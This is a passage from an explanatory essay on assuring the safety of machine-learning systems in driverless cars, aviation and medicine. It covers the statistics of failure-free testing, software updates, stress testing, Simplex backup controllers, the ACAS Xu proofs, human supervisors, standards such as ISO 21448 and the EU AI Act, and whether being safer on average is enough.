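The best choice, in bold, moves down the table as failures become more serious. A developer should accept 50 misses in a program that suggests films, but nearly 2,000 false alarms may be reasonable where a miss could injure someone.

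People may not respond to the alarms as the calculation assumes. In the middle row, 83 of the 578 alarms are real, or about one in seven. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, there would be about 500 false alarms and 8 real ones. A person who has checked 60 harmless inputs in a row may not look closely at the next. A person may also be unavailable, as when Waymo's remote staff fell behind during the San Francisco power cut.

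A warning can also come too late to be of much use. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning did not collapse until eight moves after its mistake.

The number of missed failures is the hardest figure in the table to obtain. A developer can count false alarms on ordinary inputs, which are plentiful, but can count misses only on unfamiliar inputs that someone has already collected. In the ImageNet tests, the share of misses ranged from 1 to 65 per cent, depending on which unfamiliar pictures the researchers used.

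## Using such programs where a failure can kill: testing, design and regulation

A developer who can't count the failures that a detector misses can still test the whole system and see how often it fails. For rare failures, this takes a great deal of testing. If a dangerous situation arises in a fraction p of all cases, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

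Suppose the situation arises once in 10,000 trips.

| Test trips | Chance that none of them includes the situation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

On average, the situation turns up once in 10,000 trips, but more than a third of tests of that length would miss it entirely.

The same formula shows how much a perfect test result can establish. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hospital that tries a program on 1,000 patients without a fatal error can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a fatal error rate above about 0.3 per cent. This confidence level means that a program with a higher rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being lower. That chance also depends on what people knew about the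 program before the test.

### A billion hours without a failure

The best-known safety target for aircraft systems is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

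In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated the average time testers would wait to see a failure. The table compares this wait for the two targets, with different numbers of copies running day and night.

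| Copies on test | Test without failures needed for 10⁻⁹ per hour | Average wait for one failure at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 34,200 years | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years | 114 years |

Some programs can run much faster in a test than in use. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's average wait falls to 1.3 years. This could help with a program that gives each patient one recommendation, if somebody can work out the right answer to every test case. It doesn't help with flight control, where the program may receive ten inputs a second.

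Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures usually show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

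### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars, using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rate for 2025 was 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), so the answers have hardly changed. The table gives the distances for deaths at the 2025 rate and the paper's own figures for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

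| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur in the test | 272 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is close to human drivers' | 8.7 billion | 125 million |
| That a rate 20% lower than human drivers' really is lower | 11.2 billion | 161 million |

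The mileage in the last row is also large enough to give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to drive the 272 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11.2 billion.

More recent figures cover only part of a year. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, while NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which uses a separate series, puts it at 1.12 for the first six months. These rates would change the 272 million miles to 303 million and 267 million, respectively. Waymo's cars had driven roughly 240 million miles by mid-November 2026, which is enough to compare injuries with human drivers' but far short of the billions of miles needed to measure a death rate.

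A developer also knows something about a car before testing it on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how much this knowledge could shorten the test. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident, from simulations and checks on a simple backup system, that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To be cautious, the researchers assume that if the engineers are wrong, the car is only slightly worse than a human driver, because such a small difference is hard to detect.

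The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1. A car as safe as the engineers believe would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, while one no better than a human driver would do so 47 per cent of the time. A test of that length with no deaths roughly doubles the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. If the engineers start with only 10 per cent confidence, they need 476 million miles without a death to reach the same probability. Kalra and Paddock's method gives 275 million at the same death rate.

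The calculation is sound, but its result depends heavily on a judgement the engineers make before the test. If their 90 per cent was too optimistic, 69 million miles will prove much less than it seems to. In December 2025 a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who had worked on this problem, wrote that people were still claiming great safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

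### Why updates weaken the evidence

These calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Updates can introduce new faults, such as Waymo's school-bus fault. At Waymo's mid-2025 pace of 2 million miles a week, 272 million miles would take 136 weeks, so the company could not change its software for more than two and a half years.

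Evidence gathered before an update is still of some use, because most of the program usually stays the same. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can raise the failure rate, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A developer's good record helps only a little. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 updates without a serious fault, the chance of a serious fault in the next one is therefore 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

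Zhao and colleagues also note that if a test car kills someone, the developer will have to change the design, and the change may make the data on deaths obsolete.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a simpler change, in which the same car with the same software goes from winter to summer driving. The calculation assumed that an assessor was 80 per cent confident of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones.

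Old evidence also adds less as it accumulates. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding 1,000 from winter raised the assessor's confidence that the summer failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 from 84 to 90 per cent. More winter driving would add little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The study left software updates for future work. Earlier driving may be even weaker evidence after an update, because weather records can show that summer has less rain, but there is no similarly simple way to show that new software is no worse.

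### Simulation and deliberate searches

A developer can repeat a simulated test after every update, and can make rare events common. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 miles. A simulator can make this happen every second mile on average and count each resulting crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. This makes up for having too few test miles, and the estimate will be right on average if real drivers cut in as often as the developer believes and behave like the simulated ones. But simulation can't include a situation that nobody thought to put in, such as the traffic break that one of Waymo's cars tried to pass.

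Another approach is to search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of another aircraft, and learns by trial and error to cause a collision. Unlike the KataGo adversary, it looks for the failure most likely to happen by chance.

Suppose another aircraft can cause a near collision in two ways. It can make one violent turn, with probability 0.001, followed by two ordinary movements with probability 0.9 each. Or it can make three mild turns with probability 0.2 each. The first sequence has a probability of about 0.0008 and the second 0.008, so the search should choose the mild turns. Without a preference for likelier sequences, it might return only freak accidents that no system could avoid.

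Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to warn pilots of collisions, and reported the near collisions they found to its developers. They also built a version that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not, which would be well suited to testing software updates. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none. The probabilities also come from a model, so the search may pass over an event that is common in reality but rare in the model.

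### Limiting where people use the system

If developers can't make a program safe everywhere, they can restrict its operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to be used. Waymo did this when it kept its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. A narrow domain also makes testing more informative, because all the test miles are driven in places where the car will be used.

The failure rate depends on how often each permitted condition occurs, not just on which conditions are permitted. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' example, 14 per cent of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9 per cent in summer. If a car failed in 1 of every 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 of every 100,000 others, its failure rate would be 50 per cent higher in winter, even if the permitted conditions were the same all year.

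A restriction can fail if people don't predict where the dangerous conditions will occur, or if the car doesn't detect that it has met conditions outside its domain, which is difficult for the same reasons that unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect. A restriction also doesn't protect against faults inside the domain. School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so no sensible limit on city driving would have kept Waymo's cars away from them.

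### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also let a complex program run the system and keep a simpler one ready as a backup. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a runtime monitor that switches between them. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight controls backed by simpler ones based on those of the older 747.

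The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose that a learned program drives a car at 10 metres a second, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the car by 5 metres a second every second. The car then needs

v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another metre between checks, so the monitor should switch as soon as it finds an obstacle less than 11 metres ahead. For this particular danger, nobody has to understand how the learned program chooses its actions, because the car can stop in time whatever the program does at that speed.

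The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet road where the brakes work half as well, the car needs 20 metres to stop. A monitor set for dry roads would switch too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 metres a second. The monitor also works only if the obstacle is detected, so it can't make up for sensors or recognition software that miss a pedestrian. And the simple controller needs a safe action to take. Braking is usually safe in a city, but a car that stops on a freeway creates a new danger, and an aircraft can't stop in the air.

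*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar design for driverless cars. A checker can approve the main program's plan, reject it or switch to a fallback. The checker can also make mistakes, which are hard to count. If it brakes the car and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

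The records also need to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a checker makes 50,000 decisions, with two errors of each kind. If the log gave only the total of four errors, an assessor couldn't tell this checker from one that had missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that records without this detail can make a system look much safer than the evidence justifies, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

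Updating the main program can weaken the evidence that an unchanged monitor works. Zhao and colleagues point out that the main program's behaviour determines which dangerous situations the monitor must handle. A monitor with an excellent record against the old program's mistakes may do worse against the new program's.

Having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote is a weaker safeguard because, like models trained on the same data, the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose two versions each fail on 1 per cent of inputs, all among the hardest 2 per cent, where each version has a 50 per cent chance of failing. Both then fail on 0.5 per cent of inputs (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that using separately written programs did improve reliability in experiments, but by much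 less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated condition for every input in some range, including rare inputs that testing a sample could miss. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft.

An early version of ACAS Xu used a table of more than two gigabytes to choose its advice. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary.

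Each network has 300 ReLU units, which are either on (passing their input through) or off. If we knew which were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula and be easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programming to such networks. It splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, which avoids most of the combinations.

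They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. No number of simulated flights could prove this, because the range they checked contains infinitely many inputs. They also found inputs for which some networks violated other conditions.

The proof covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and high speeds. Even within those limits, it shows only that the network advises some turn, which might be too weak or in the wrong direction.

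In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, in which the aircraft turns, receives new advice and turns again. Even under generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flies straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision. This shows that a network can be proven to meet a condition and still fail at its purpose. It is not evidence that ACAS Xu is unsafe in service, because the networks were an early prototype.

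Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out in 1993 that a proof can contain a mistake and, more basically, that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. The problem is worse for a program that works from camera images. The five inputs to ACAS Xu have a physical meaning, so engineers can write down what "straight ahead" means. Nobody can write an exact formula for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, or therefore state the condition a pedestrian detector would have to meet, let alone prove that the detector meets it.

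### People as the fallback

Many systems rely on a person to take over when the program fails. Uber's test car in Tempe relied on its operator, who was looking at a phone. Managers could review what operators had been doing only afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) attributes the Tempe death, and a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, mainly to people's lack of engagement with the safety feature rather than to a technical fault in it.

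Blaming the operator makes the problem seem easier to solve than it is, though the blame is partly fair. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the rarest and hardest situations while taking away the practice that would help them cope. People are also poor at watching for something that almost never happens, so a supervisor is less likely to be ready as the program improves and fails less often. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about the drivers who supervise test cars.

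Better software can bring less benefit than expected if its supervisor becomes less alert. As an invented example, suppose that a program makes 100 dangerous errors a year and an alert supervisor catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 10. The developer then cuts the errors to 10 a year, but the supervisor, who now has almost nothing to do, catches only 40 per cent, leaving 6. The tenfold cut in the program's errors has reduced the number that go uncaught by less than half.

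Handing a decision to a person works best when the program can safely wait for an answer. A hospital program can hold an unusual case for a doctor, and a slow-moving driverless car can stop and alert a remote operator. Even then, the person can help only if the program warns them.

### Standards and law in late 2026

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad described ISO 26262 as the baseline safety standard for road vehicles' electronics. It covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error that makes a component malfunction. A driverless car can be dangerous even when every component works as intended, so three other documents cover what ISO 26262 leaves out.

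ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system's intended design is inadequate for a situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Floodwater on a fast road was an unknown hazardous scenario for Waymo's cars until one drove into it. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and look for unknown ones until there is good reason to think the remaining risk is acceptable.

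It is hard for testers to know when to stop looking for new kinds of unusual event. In 1953 I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate how often new kinds will appear, which he credited to Alan Turing. If a test fleet records 10,000 unusual events, and 20 of them are of kinds recorded only once, then about 0.2 per cent of future unusual events will be of a kind not yet recorded. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be.

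ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning in road vehicles and covers the choice of training data. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. It also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or prescribe particular road tests. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. They can make a developer look for gaps and explain its reasoning, but even a careful safety case can omit a hazard that neither its writer nor its assessor thought of.

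Aviation authorities have long known that testing can't show that software fails as rarely as 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that this target for airliners excluded software faults. Regulators instead look at how carefully a company developed the software, for example whether it can trace each part of the code to a requirement. Tracing doesn't work well for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

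The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which adds checks on the training data, the training process and how well the trained program handles new data. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act more independently. In November 2025 it published more detailed proposals for public comment. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes programs that stop learning before release from those that continue to learn in use, and recommends beginning with lower-risk applications. Programs that keep learning are especially difficult to approve because they change after testing. Neither the concept paper nor the roadmap is a binding rule.

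Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. It doesn't define "appropriate" with a number, and a stated average accuracy could hide a rare but fatal failure.

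These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies directly to much medical software but not to cars or aircraft. The European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the separate laws for those vehicles.

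### Should safer on average be enough?

There is a strong case for using a program that fails in strange ways if it causes fewer deaths than people do. NHTSA estimates that deaths on American roads fell 6.7 per cent in 2025, from 39,254 to about 36,600. If self-driving cars with a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers did all the driving, more than 7,000 fewer people would die each year. Kalra and Paddock warn that wrongly concluding that such cars are no better than human drivers would needlessly prolong the present risks.

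People who make this argument can add that humans also fail in strange ways. Drivers fall asleep or look at a phone while moving at 70 miles an hour, and we don't ban driving. Someone a drunk driver would have killed has as much reason as anyone to want the safer system. A developer can also fix a fault in every car at once, whereas each new human driver has to learn from the beginning.

One objection is that an average can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. Suppose that human drivers kill 5 road workers and 95 other road users, while driverless cars covering the same distance kill 15 road workers and 60 others. Total deaths fall from 100 to 75, but the danger to road workers triples. The workers didn't agree to this, and they may gain little from the safer rides. This is a good reason to keep the cars out of construction zones until they improve, as California did in effect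 when it barred Waymo from its freeways. It is a much weaker reason to keep them off city streets, where they may be saving lives.

Another objection is that the program's past average may leave out its worst failures. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, but a faulty update can affect a whole fleet on the same day. Suppose a fleet drives 10 billion miles a year, over which human drivers would cause 110 deaths. The fleet normally causes 50, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update or an attack kills 7,000 people. These numbers are invented and deliberately severe. The true average is then about 120 deaths a year, which is worse than human drivers, but there is a 90 per cent chance that no such disaster would occur in ten years, and the recorded average would then be 50.

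Developers can reduce this danger without giving up the benefits by sending an update to a few cars first, keeping a way to stop the fleet, and running a simple backup that doesn't depend on the updated software. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on a similar plan for introducing driverless cars, in which a company starts with limited use and expands only as safe operation justifies more confidence. Starting small limits the harm from an early mistake, but a fault that appears only in rare conditions could still reach the whole fleet.

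Some people would still object to a death that any attentive person could easily have prevented, even if the program had saved several others. The objection is serious, and the victim's family is entitled to an explanation and to hold the company responsible. But without the program, other people would die in ways it could easily have prevented, and their families would have a similar complaint. These people are harder to identify, because if the program is used, the crashes that would have killed them don't happen.

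Good average performance is therefore a good reason to use a program in the conditions where it was measured, if no group of people faces much greater danger as a result, but a poor reason to use it in new conditions. If a hospital found that a program ranked ordinary pneumonia patients by risk better than its doctors did, that would still be no reason to let the program send home patients who also have asthma.
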